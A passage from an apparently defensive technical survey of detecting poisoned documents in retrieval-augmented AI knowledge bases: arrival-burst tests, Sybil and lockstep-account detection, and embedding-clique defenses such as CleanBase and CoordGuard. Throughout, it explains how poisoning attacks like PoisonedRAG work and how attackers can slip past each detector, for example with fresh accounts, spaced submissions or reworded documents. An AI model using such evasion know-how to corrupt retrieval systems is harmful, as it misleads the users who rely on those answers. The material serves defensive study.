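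This detector outperformed others that used the wording of reviews and the behavior of reviewers. It also caught 85.41% of "raised" accounts, which spammers first use normally for a while to build a reputation. That figure doesn't account for honest users flagged by mistake. The labels came from Dianping's filter, which combined more than 100 algorithms. Some of these may have used timing, so the detector may have partly relearned the filter's rules. He and Hollenbeck (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, had direct evidence of fake reviews on Amazon, but their detector uses the network of reviewers instead of timing.

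Li and colleagues' method also needs a posting history for each account. A new account that submits three documents to a knowledge base provides only two gaps between submissions. They used the same timing data to find accounts that were active at the same times, an approach that may be more useful when each account has posted little.

Ye and colleagues designed their system for live monitoring. It forecasts a product's number of positive or negative reviews, or tracks its average rating, and raises an alarm when the latest figure is unexpected. It then checks other signals, such as the share of reviews from new accounts. In 1.1 million reviews from an app store, it found one game with surges of positive reviews in weeks 168, 175, 182 and 189, mostly from accounts that had never posted before. Neither dataset had labels, so the researchers report case studies instead of error rates. They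 warn that a surge alone does not show spamming.

Bursts still occur now that language models can write the reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found that suspected AI-generated reviews sometimes arrive in same-day surges for one company. Some of the reviews that got past the platform's filter seem to have come on days of moderate volume, perhaps because the filter had already removed the larger surges.

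All of this probably overstates how well timing would work on a knowledge base. The more genuine reviews a product has, the more fake ones it takes to shift its rating. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the average by half a star takes at least one fake review for every seven genuine ones, so a product with 700 genuine reviews needs at least 100 fakes. A poisoning campaign can be as small as PoisonedRAG's five documents, and a burst that small is much harder to tell from chance.

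### Honest causes of bursts

Ye and colleagues' system also flagged an app that makes a whip sound. The television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* had featured the app in an episode on March 8, 2012, and real users began downloading and reviewing it the next day. Knowledge bases also get legitimate bursts of arrivals. A baseline can allow for many of them if it predicts a count for each day instead of using one average all year.

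Quarterly reports are the easiest to predict, because the operator can compare each reporting day with earlier ones. If the last four reporting days brought 9, 12, 10 and 13 documents, the expected count is 11, and a count of 12 should not raise an alarm. But three fabricated reports would raise the expected count only to 14. A Poisson count with a mean of 11 reaches 14 or more about 22% of the time, so an alarm that allows for this normal variation would also miss the attack.

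Learning seasonal patterns automatically can also make regular attacks look normal. The game in Ye and colleagues' study received its fake reviews every seven weeks, and a baseline that adapted too readily would have included them in the seasonal pattern. Operators should tie seasonal allowances to events they know about, such as a reporting date, and exclude confirmed attacks from the history.

The operator usually knows the date of a product release in advance and can raise the expected count for that product's topics by the increase seen at earlier launches. The date has to come from the company's own release calendar, since an attacker can write a fake announcement.

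Bulk imports need different treatment because their size varies so much. If the ingestion software records which job brought in each document, the burst test can count a whole job as one arrival. Whoever approves the job then has to check its contents, because an attacker could add files to the source folder before the import and the burst test would not detect them.

Breaking news is harder to account for because it isn't scheduled. One approach is to monitor a few trusted feeds and raise the expected count in proportion to their coverage. If those feeds carry ten times their usual number of stories on the example topic, its expected count rises from 0.2 to 2 documents a day. Three or more documents would then arrive on about a third of days, so the test would rightly not flag them. An attacker can exploit this too, by waiting for a big story and publishing false pages about it that afternoon.

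Setting a separate baseline for each ingestion route can limit the damage. The finance department's account might be allowed a dozen documents on reporting day while the limit for the public web form stays the same. An attacker would then need access to the finance account to exploit the higher limit.

### Timing on RAG stores

No published study appears to have measured how well arrival timing alone detects poisoning in a RAG store. Researchers have paid more attention to other signals. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five of these, including contradictions between documents and unusual embeddings. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, uses bursts of arrivals as one of three metadata signals for protecting an AI agent's memory. Thornton proposes watching for bursts of retrievals rather than arrivals, in which a system suddenly retrieves a previously dormant document more often. Thornton did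 not test this idea because it requires a long-running system.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers mostly test poisoning defenses on collections that are static or that they built in one batch. These collections have no natural history of arrivals, so a researcher would have to invent one, and the invented schedule would largely determine how well a burst test performed.

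Xu and colleagues simulate a live stream in which an attacker adds documents either steadily or in bursts. Their detector uses embeddings to measure how repetitive a passage is and how far it is from existing posts. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages of the type it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 when the researchers disguised them with natural-sounding text. Rewording would not affect a burst test, which is a good reason to try one alongside detectors like this.

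A burst test would still react late, because an alarm set at three arrivals cannot go off until the third document appears. In the same experiments, a system that accepted documents before checking them made each one searchable within three milliseconds, so the first two may already have shaped answers before the alarm goes off, unless the operator holds new documents back.

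## Finding accounts under common control

A burst test counts documents but ignores who submitted them. Three pages submitted within an hour by one person with three accounts are more worrying than three from strangers, so it helps to look for accounts that one party controls. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the name Sybils for such false identities and showed how hard they are to prevent.

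Douceur considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to have them do something one party could not, such as solve two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members, and one who gets the puzzles one after another can pass as any number. Members could also vouch for newcomers, but if three vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker with three accepted identities can add as many more as they like. Except under unrealistic conditions, only a trusted authority that vouches for identities can rule out Sybils, which are multiple identities controlled by one party.

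A company wiki with verified staff accounts has an authority that issues identities, usually the department that opens an account for each new employee. An outsider who wants to look like five employees therefore has to steal five accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, but companies often make exceptions for contractors, test accounts and automated tools.

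The open web meets only half of the requirement in Douceur's result. The domain registry prevents two parties from holding the same name, but it lets one party hold as many names as it can pay for. If a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker can look like five publishers for $50 a year. Accounts on forums and public wikis can be free. An operator who takes in material from these sources can't prove that two accounts have different owners and has to estimate from their behavior how likely that is.

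### Accounts that act in lockstep

Facebook had this problem with Likes, which people can buy to make a Page look popular. An attacker rarely controls enough accounts to use fresh ones for every customer, so the same accounts Like many of the same Pages at about the same times. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, called this lockstep behavior and defined it with three numbers. A group is suspicious if at least n accounts all Liked the same m Pages, and if for each Page j there is a time tⱼ such that

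|tᵢⱼ − tⱼ| ≤ Δt for every account i in the group

where tᵢⱼ is when account i Liked Page j. Each Page has its own window, so a group that Likes one Page in January and another in July still matches. A looser version lets each account miss a few of the Pages.

To find such groups, CopyCatch starts from a random Like and collects the accounts that Liked the same Page at around the same time. It then looks for other Pages those accounts have in common, adjusts the time windows to fit, and repeats until the group stops changing. The researchers ran this search from many starting points at once on up to 10.4 billion Likes. They investigated 22 of the groups it found and judged the Likes in all of them to be deceitful. Only five groups came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery, so accounts under common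 control are often real people's accounts that someone has hijacked.

With example limits of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week, an attacker using the most obvious strategy to promote 100 Pages with 1,000 accounts could safely add 5,824 Likes at once, instead of 100,000. That would severely restrict someone selling Likes, but a poisoning campaign can succeed with five documents.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built a more general system called SynchroTrap. It handles actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their actions that match:

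similarity = matches / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matches)

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a group. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team inspected samples and confirmed more than 99% of the accounts as malicious. The system discarded groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because the team had found that almost every account in the larger groups was malicious. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy on small groups, such as groups of five.

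In a knowledge base, the closest equivalent of a Like is submitting a document on a narrow topic or editing a particular page. The shared object can also be the internet address or upload key used for a submission. CopyCatch's m is then the number of topics on which the accounts' submissions or edits coincide. A campaign against a single question has only one topic, so m has to be set to 1. The definition then reduces to the burst test, with the added condition that the documents come from different accounts.

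### Trust that spreads from known accounts

Another approach uses the links between accounts. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but must persuade real people to link to any of them. The false accounts should therefore have few links to honest ones.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) lets one member of a network decide whether to accept another. Each account traces a long route from friend to friend, and every account along the way has a fixed rule for where a route goes next. A member accepts a stranger if their routes cross. To reach an honest member's route, a route from a false account must pass through one of the few links between false accounts and honest people. Routes that pass through the same link merge, which limits how many false accounts the member can accept.

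Yu and colleagues simulated a network of a million accounts in which attackers had 2,500 links to honest people. The limit on false accounts held for 99.8% of honest accounts, but it allows about 1,900 false accounts, roughly the length of the route, for each link the attackers obtain. The researchers wanted to stop attackers from outvoting everyone else, which takes many accounts. An attacker who needs only five accounts in a knowledge base could get them all in through one gullible colleague.

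SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed for social networks, ranks accounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. The operator checks a few accounts by hand and gives them all the trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

new trust of v = sum over v's friends u of (trust of u / number of u's friends)

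After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, the system stops and divides each account's trust by its number of friends. The accounts with the least trust per friend are the most suspicious. In the researchers' example, a single link joins a group of five honest accounts to a group of four false ones, and 648 units of trust start on two of the honest accounts. After four rounds, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend and the false ones between 5 and 18. The system must stop early because every account would end up with 27 units per friend if the rounds continued indefinitely.

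The Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank on its 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Just above those 200,000, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes that had befriended many real users ranked higher. *Íntegro* (2015) warns that fake accounts can befriend many real users through simple social engineering.

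A wiki could count two accounts as friends if each has approved the other's edits, or if one invited the other. On the open web, the nearest substitute is a link from a trusted site. Newcomers are hard to judge in both cases. Cao and colleagues postponed judging Tuenti's newest users because honest ones had too few friends to rank well. Even those users had at least one link, because Tuenti was invitation-only and every new account was connected to whoever invited it. An honest person who submits a first page through a public form has no links, so links can't distinguish that person from a Sybil.

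*Friend or Faux* (2020) comes closer to solving this. Its system, SybilEdge, looks at whom a new Facebook account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. For accounts that had sent only a few requests, it had a better than 90% chance of ranking a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. A wiki could record whether experienced editors keep, correct or revert a newcomer's first few edits. Their reactions would depend partly on the content of the edits, but the detector would use only the reactions.

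### Accounts that share unusual behavior

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) notes that covert groups have good reason to avoid visible friendships. Much recent work therefore builds co-action networks, which link accounts that do the same unusual things, even if they have no declared connection.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding coordinated accounts. The analyst first chooses a trace that independent people would be unlikely to share, such as an image or a sequence of hashtags. A program then lists which accounts left which traces, scores each pair by how much their traces overlap, and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. The accounts that remain connected form the suspected groups.

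A trace that many accounts left is weak evidence that any two of them are under common control, so the score often weights each trace by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that left it. A trace left by half of all accounts has a weight of 0.69, while one left by 1% has a weight of 4.61. Cosine similarity, used earlier for embeddings, then measures how similar the two accounts' weighted lists are.

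Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

| Shared trace | Minimum activity per account | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Account names passed between accounts | 10 log entries | 7,879 accounts in groups that shared names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | 315 accounts in three groups, for and against the protests |
| Identical hashtag sequences in one day | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags a day | 1,809 accounts across 617 daily groups |
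| Retweets about Syria's White Helmets | 10 retweets | Opposing groups for and against the volunteers |
| Tweets in the same 30-minute periods | 8 tweets | Groups promoting cryptocurrencies, plus unrelated spam |

In a knowledge base, the equivalent of a shared hashtag might be an obscure source that several documents cite, an unusual file template, or the same rare version of an upload tool. No single trace is likely to work for every campaign. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by five traces, and three (hashtags, links and images) left no pairs of accounts after the researchers removed weak connections.

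### Five accounts

Suppose the router manufacturer from the earlier example lets registered users submit pages. Over 90 days, 1,000 accounts have contributed. There are 200 narrow topics with ten contributors each, and a major firmware release that 500 accounts wrote about. Five of the accounts have these records:

| Account | Password reset | Guest network | Port forwarding | Parental controls | Firmware release |
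|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mon 14:02 | Tue 09:10 | Thu 16:30 | | |
| B | Mon 14:20 | Tue 09:45 | Thu 16:41 | | |
| C | Mon 14:35 | Tue 09:31 | | | Wed 10:05 |
| D | | | Fri 11:00 | | Wed 10:20 |
| E | Next Mon 08:15 | | | Sat 12:00 | Wed 10:40 |

CopyCatch's rule, set to three accounts, two topics and a one-hour window, picks out A, B and C. Accounts C, D and E are also active within an hour of each other, but only on the firmware release.

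SynchroTrap's formula gives A and B a similarity of 3/(3 + 3 − 3) = 1. A and C score 2/(3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5, as do B and C. The pairs that share only the firmware release score 0.25 or less, so a threshold of 0.4 gives the same group.

A co-action score that ignores time gives less clear results. Without weights, D and E have a similarity of 0.41 just because both wrote about the firmware. Weighting by rarity lowers their score to 0.02 and gives A and C a score of 0.81. But A and D, who wrote about port forwarding on different days, still score 0.57, because D has submitted only two pages and one coincidence makes up much of its record. Pacheco and colleagues set minimum activity levels to avoid matches based on so little evidence.

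A better check estimates how often a given overlap would happen by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) does this by repeatedly shuffling which accounts are linked to which actions, then measuring how often the shuffled data are as similar as the real data. This is meant to discount the overlap that popular items and busy accounts would create anyway.

In this example, if D had picked its narrow topic at random, there would be a 1.5% chance that it was one of A's three. If C had picked its two at random, the chance that both were among A's three would be about 1 in 6,600. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every pair had records like A's and C's, about 75 pairs would overlap this much by chance. The match between A and B is much stronger and would occur by chance about once in 1.3 million tries.

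Timing strengthens the weak case against C. If submissions were spread evenly over the 90 days, the chance that two of them would arrive within an hour of each other is about 1 in 1,080. The chance that C would match A's topics and times on both occasions by coincidence is then about 1 in 8 billion. The true probability is much higher because honest submissions arrive in clumps, but topics and timing together are still far more informative than topics alone.

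Tight connections within a group are weak evidence of coordination on their own. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) finds that analysts can nearly always extract groups of accounts with significantly dense overlap, whether or not an operation is detectable in the data. Detection depends on group size, population size and signal strength. A group of three to five accounts among thousands is hard to detect because the group is small and the population is large, so the signal for each pair has to be very strong.

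### Accounts that act once

Now suppose that A, B and C each submit only the password page and never return. CopyCatch's rule doesn't flag them, because they coincide on only one topic and the rule requires two. SynchroTrap's formula gives each pair of them the maximum similarity of 1, but it would also give 1 to any two unrelated accounts that each submitted a single page on the same topic within an hour. Among 10,000 topics that each gain 0.2 documents a day, about 17 pairs of documents on the same topic arrive within an hour of each other every day by chance.

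The main weakness of the social-media analogy is that its detection methods rely on accounts that act repeatedly. The accounts SynchroTrap caught each performed between about 24 and 490 actions in a month, depending on the type of action. Pacheco and colleagues' activity filters would have removed every account that acted only once. The filters are reasonable, because an account with one action gives these methods almost nothing to compare.

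The analogy also depends on why attackers reuse accounts. Cao and colleagues attribute synchronized behavior to costs and deadlines, since attackers pay for machines and accounts, and their customers want a certain number of Likes by a certain date. Someone who plants five documents needs only five accounts and can take months. An attacker who wants to change the answers to 50 questions, with five documents for each, must plant 250 documents and either open 250 accounts or reuse some. Lockstep detection is therefore much more promising against broad campaigns than against narrow ones.

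When accounts act only once, the operator can still compare how they were set up. Pacheco and colleagues list creation dates, profile descriptions and pictures among the traces that may reveal coordination. A site that runs its own submission form can also log each account's internet address, browser and email domain. Suppose three accounts each submit one page about password resets. If all three were opened within ten minutes from the same address, that is stronger evidence of common control than the shared topic alone.

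Account details such as internet and email addresses are easier to vary than behavior over months. The two million malicious accounts that SynchroTrap detected used about 1.2 million internet addresses, including some from public access points and rented cloud servers. Their email addresses came mainly from ordinary providers such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail. An operator who only crawls other people's sites usually can't see these details, and may have only a username and a domain.

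Unlike a social network, a knowledge base can hold new documents for a day with little disruption, so the operator could review the pages from A, B and C together.

### Activists, fans and colleagues

The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found through hashtag sequences on October 22, 2018, had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump. This app supported stricter gun laws by tweeting at President Trump about gun deaths on behalf of its users. The method correctly identified the accounts as coordinated, but people who install a campaign's app may sincerely support it, and the researchers say their method cannot determine intent or authenticity.

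Checking whether the accounts are automated wouldn't separate activists from impostors. In two of the three studies where Pacheco and colleagues could measure automation, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. The researchers also warn that share buttons on news sites cause strangers to post identical messages. In a knowledge base, 20 customers might similarly submit the same troubleshooting steps because a support agent sent them all the same email.

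Fans are easier to rule out when many people share their interest. Many accounts may mention the same celebrity, but weighting traces by rarity removes most of that overlap. It works less well for a small fan community, whose favorite topics are rare in the collection as a whole. Ten fans of a discontinued router might write about the same five obscure faults for years and look much like a campaign. Requiring submissions to coincide in time would clear most of them, unless they tend to post at the same time, such as after a weekly meeting.

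Colleagues are probably the hardest group to tell apart. Yu et al. describe an earlier method that distinguishes parties by their position on the network, and note that it might treat everyone on a university campus as one party. Offices pose the same problem because their staff share an internet address, use the same templates and write about the same product on the same afternoon. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume legitimate users act with some individuality. That assumption may not hold for colleagues, because employers often train staff to work in the same way.

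Stricter filters reduce these false alarms but can miss small groups. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% or 1% of connections in three of their studies, and they recommend that a person inspect what remains. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* notes that comparison with a suitable control can also change conclusions about supposed coordination. For a product launch, a suitable control would be the same company's previous launch, because a comparison with randomly shuffled data would make any launch team look suspicious.

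A company can go further, because it already knows who works with whom. If the staff directory lists four writers on one team, the detector can count them as a single source, since teammates normally act together. Four accounts from departments that never collaborate would deserve more attention if they all wrote about the same obscure setting within an hour. A public site could invite contributors to declare an employer or group. Honest members would lose little, and coordination among accounts that claim to be strangers would then be stronger evidence of deception.

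## Finding tight clusters in embedding space

An attacker can get past timing and account checks by opening a new account for each document and waiting several weeks between submissions. But the documents still have to match the target question and support the same false answer, and both requirements push their embeddings close together.

### Why outlier detection fails

Most anomaly detectors look for outliers, which are points far from all the others, such as a gardening article in a collection of router manuals. A poisoned document about resetting a router's password is not an outlier, because it has to be close to the question, and the legitimate documents on the subject are close to it too. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) call such a document a "dense inlier" in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*.

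Researchers planted three passages for each of 1,000 questions and had the system retrieve five passages per question. About 53% of the time, all three planted passages were among the five, making them the majority. Filtering out the least relevant passages removed all the retrieved poison in only 8% of attacks, and filtering out the most isolated passages did so in only 17%. When three of the five passages are planted, the most isolated one may well be legitimate.

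Defenses that trust an answer because several passages agree on it have a similar weakness, since an attacker can plant several passages that agree. RobustRAG, an earlier defense, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In the same tests, the attack succeeded against RobustRAG 23% of the time when one of the top five passages was planted, and 59% when three were.

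A detector therefore has to look for groups of documents that are too close together. It can search the whole knowledge base for them in advance, or check only the few documents retrieved for a question.

### Scanning the whole knowledge base

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, take the first approach. Their program embeds every document and links it to the ten documents most similar to it by cosine similarity. It then takes a random half of the links, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores, and deletes every link in the whole graph that does not exceed

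τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all still linked to each other. It flags every document in a clique.

The program relies mainly on the threshold to separate poisoned documents from honest ones. Every document has ten nearest neighbors, however distant, and those neighbors are often neighbors of each other. Without the threshold, the program flagged 99.5% of the honest documents in one collection.

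Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six public collections and nine attacks. On average, it flagged about 1.9% of honest documents. The share of poisoned documents it missed ranged from 0% to 34%, depending on the attack. The two versions of PoisonedRAG show how much the results varied between collections:

| Collection | Documents | Honest documents flagged | Missed, basic PoisonedRAG | Missed, optimized PoisonedRAG |
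|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The basic attack's five documents all open with the target question, which keeps them close together. In the optimized version, the attacker knows the search system's embedding model and adjusts the opening words of each document separately until it scores well. The documents all end up near the question but use different words, so fewer pairs exceed the threshold. The average for this attack is 34%, but the miss rate on Natural Questions is nearly three in four.

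On Natural Questions, a false-positive rate of 1.8% means that about 48,000 honest documents are flagged along with roughly 450 of the 500 poisoned ones.

Detectors that read one document at a time did worse than CleanBase. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that looks for hidden instructions, flagged 28% of honest documents on average. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of honest documents but missed 98% of the basic PoisonedRAG documents, which contain false statements but no instructions. CleanBase took a minute to process FiQA's 57,638 documents. When Jin and colleagues removed the documents CleanBase flagged in HotpotQA, the basic attack's success rate fell from 97% to 6%.

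The method may perform much worse with a different embedding model or similarity measure. On Natural Questions, replacing the default model with ANCE, another common one, raised the share of missed documents from 9.6% to 92.6%. Comparing embeddings by dot product instead of cosine similarity had almost the same effect.

### What the mathematical bounds guarantee

Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits on both kinds of error, for a slightly stricter version of the program that links two documents only if each is among the other's nearest neighbors. Let p be the chance that two documents from outside the same campaign have a similarity above τ. Let N be the number of documents, M the number of poisoned ones, k the number of neighbors (ten) and λ = Mp. Leaving out some smaller terms, the false-positive rate is at most

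1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ (k − 1)λ + C(N − 1, k) p^k

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from the other N − 1. The first term covers an honest document whose neighbors happen to be linked to one another. The second covers honest documents that link to poisoned ones, and the third covers a document so typical that it fills all ten places with strong links.

The limit is useful only if p is tiny. According to the paper, p would be below 0.01 if similarities followed a bell curve. At p = 0.01, with the 2.7 million documents of Natural Questions and 500 poisoned ones, the first term alone is 36% and the total is far above 100%. At p = 0.000001, the total is about 1%. Random pairs of documents are much less alike than the nearest neighbors that set τ, so p could plausibly be that small, but an operator would have to measure it.

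The limit on misses is simpler. If s is the share of pairs within a campaign that exceed τ, the program misses at most

1 − c s³

of the poisoned documents. The cube is there because a group of three needs three links. The factor c is close to 1 as long as honest documents rarely push a campaign's members off each other's lists of neighbors. If 90% of a campaign's pairs exceed the threshold, the limit is about 27%, and if 70% do, it is about 66%. An attacker who makes the documents only slightly less alike can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably.

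Both proofs assume that each pair's similarity is independent of the others, but two pages that each resemble a third usually resemble each other. Legitimate documents about one subject are therefore more likely to form cliques than the formula predicts, so the real false-positive rate could exceed the limit.

### Auditing what one question retrieves

CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' detector, examines only the top-k documents retrieved for a question. Unlike CleanBase, it therefore has access to the question.

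It first measures how relevant each passage is to the question, sᵢ, and how similar each pair of passages is, Sᵢⱼ. Both are cosine similarities. It then gives each pair an affinity:

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Affinity uses the smaller of the two relevance scores, so a pair has a high affinity only if the passages resemble each other and both match the question closely.

Suppose someone asks the router manufacturer's assistant how to reset a password, and it retrieves a manual page (H1), a forum post (H2) and three planted pages (P1, P2 and P3). These are made-up similarities:

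| | Question | H1 | H2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.80 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| H2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| P3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |

The affinity of H1 and P1 is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and that of P1 and P2 is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. In ascending order, the ten affinities are 0.35, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.81.

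What counts as a high affinity varies by question, so CoordGuard rescales each pair's affinity. It subtracts the median (0.50 here) and divides by the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median (0.08 here). The three planted pairs score 3.9, 2.8 and 2.3. The next highest pair, H1 and P1, scores 0.75. CoordGuard links pairs that score above 1, so it links the planted pages to one another and leaves both honest pages unlinked.

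Linked passages form a component, and each component C with |C| passages gets a score:

Φ = (average similarity within C) × (average relevance of C) × ln(1 + |C|)

The score for the planted pages is 0.883 × 0.867 × ln 4, or about 1.06. If there are several components, CoordGuard picks the one with the highest score.

CleanBase would probably flag these three pages as well. If nearest neighbors across the whole knowledge base had an average similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, its threshold would be 0.80, and all three pairs of planted pages exceed that. But if P1 and P3 had a similarity of only 0.78, CleanBase would flag none of the pages, because it needs all three pairs to be linked. CoordGuard would still catch all three pages because it only needs a chain of links.

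The calculation would be the same if the three similar pages were the manufacturer's manual, its quick-start guide and a note from its support team, so CoordGuard would remove the three best sources on the subject.

### What CoordGuard's two modes cost

In its always-filter mode, CoordGuard removes the top component whenever there is one. On Natural Questions, with a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) writing the answers, this cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. Both rates cover only questions for which the search returned at least one planted passage. Accuracy without any attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, a loss of about two in five correct answers.

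That loss is unsurprising because this mode removed passages, usually about half of the five, for about 90% of the questions that nobody had attacked. Li and colleagues found that in 80% of the cases where filtering made the answer worse, it had removed the only passages that supported the right answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points while attack success fell from 73.5% to 30.9%. Honest passages from different articles are probably less alike, so the filter does less damage.

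The second mode sets a threshold for Φ. The operator runs CoordGuard on questions known to be free of poison, records the scores, and removes a component only if its score exceeds, say, 80% of them. With that setting and a different embedding model, accuracy without an attack was 31.5%, close to the original 32.8%, but the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time. An operator can choose any point between these extremes, but none gives both high accuracy and strong protection.

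Detection is difficult because honest and poisoned retrievals overlap. The researchers compared random pairs of attacked and clean questions. Across seven embedding models, the attacked question had the higher score 66% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

CoordGuard at least picks the right passages to remove. When the researchers deleted the same number at random, the attack still succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 14% with CoordGuard on the same questions. CoordGuard also worked in a more realistic test. In the main experiments, the researchers put the planted passages directly into each question's candidate pool. When they added them to the searchable collection instead, all three planted passages reached the top five only 20% of the time, and always-filtering cut attack success from 51.3% to 17.8%.

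A single planted passage is harder to defend against than several. In a test that kept the question and the honest passages fixed, attacks still succeeded 21% of the time with always-filtering when there was one planted passage, compared with 7% to 8% when there were two or three.

### Two other ways to group retrieved documents

*GuardRAG* retrieves ten documents instead of five, to bring in more honest evidence, and drops near-copies with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. To set a distance limit for each question, it finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances, and puts the limit in the middle of the largest gap. For embeddings of length 1, the straight-line distance between two documents is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity).

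In the router example, the nearest-neighbor distances are 0.45 for each planted page, 0.77 for the manual and 0.89 for the forum post. The largest gap is between 0.45 and 0.77, so the limit is 0.61. GuardRAG merges the closest groups until the average distance between those that remain exceeds the limit. This puts the planted pages together and leaves the manual and the forum post separate. Among groups of at least three, it removes the one with the highest product of relevance, size and compactness. The size term is a logarithm, as in CoordGuard.

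This method cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question and GPT-4o writing the answers. Those figures are better than CoordGuard's, but the two tests used different attacks, models and numbers of planted passages, so the results don't show which method is better.

GuardRAG can fail when honest documents agree. In one test, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. The search returned five planted passages naming Montgomery County, four honest ones supporting Lehigh County, and one irrelevant page of apartment listings. The nine passages about the town were close together, and the largest gap separated them from the listings, so GuardRAG grouped all nine and removed them. The model still answered correctly, presumably from what it had learned in training,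 since only the apartment listings were left. With a company's private documents, it would not have had that knowledge to draw on.

*GuardRAG* also reports a test with no attack, in which adding reworded versions of correct passages lowered accuracy from 90% to 72%. Exact copies caused no drop because the first step removed them. Many real knowledge bases also explain the same procedure in different words, for example in a manual, a help page and a training slide.

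*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, dividing the retrieved documents into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treating a dense group as suspicious. K-means produces two groups even if no documents were planted, so TrustRAG also compares the wording within the suspicious group using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Planted documents shared much more wording with one another than legitimate ones did, so TrustRAG keeps a group whose overlap is low.

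This first stage does little against a single planted document. With one PoisonedRAG document per question on HotpotQA and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it cut attack success only from 68% to 54%. A second stage cut it to 13%, but that stage uses the language model to judge whether the documents' claims are true by comparing them with what the model already knows. This makes it least useful for recent or private facts that the model never learned.

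The first stage does better against several planted passages. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success to 31.3% with a clean accuracy of 29.9%. CoordGuard, tuned to about the same accuracy, reduced attack success to 26.7%, a modest improvement over a much older clustering method. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, TrustRAG and CleanBase both held attacks to an average success rate of about 9%. But with TrustRAG, the system retrieved a relevant document for 55% of ordinary questions, down from 66%, while CleanBase barely changed that share. Checking retrieved documents also adds work to every question, whereas CleanBase runs in advance.

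*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also starts with K-means, then excludes documents too close to the center of their cluster. Li and colleagues report that their attack still succeeded 40.7% of the time against it. However, they describe their version of the defense as keeping the more self-consistent of two clusters, which was usually the planted one. This is nearly the opposite of the published clustering rule, so their result may be weak evidence of how the original method performs.

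### Checking documents as they arrive

Amine Raji's laboratory test applied the same idea earlier, checking embeddings before documents entered the knowledge base. This check cut attack success from 95% to 20%. Raji, posting as aminerj, reported that it did better than three defenses at the answering stage combined. One of those, a stricter prompt, only reduced success to 85%. With all five of Raji's defenses in place, the attack still succeeded 10% of the time.

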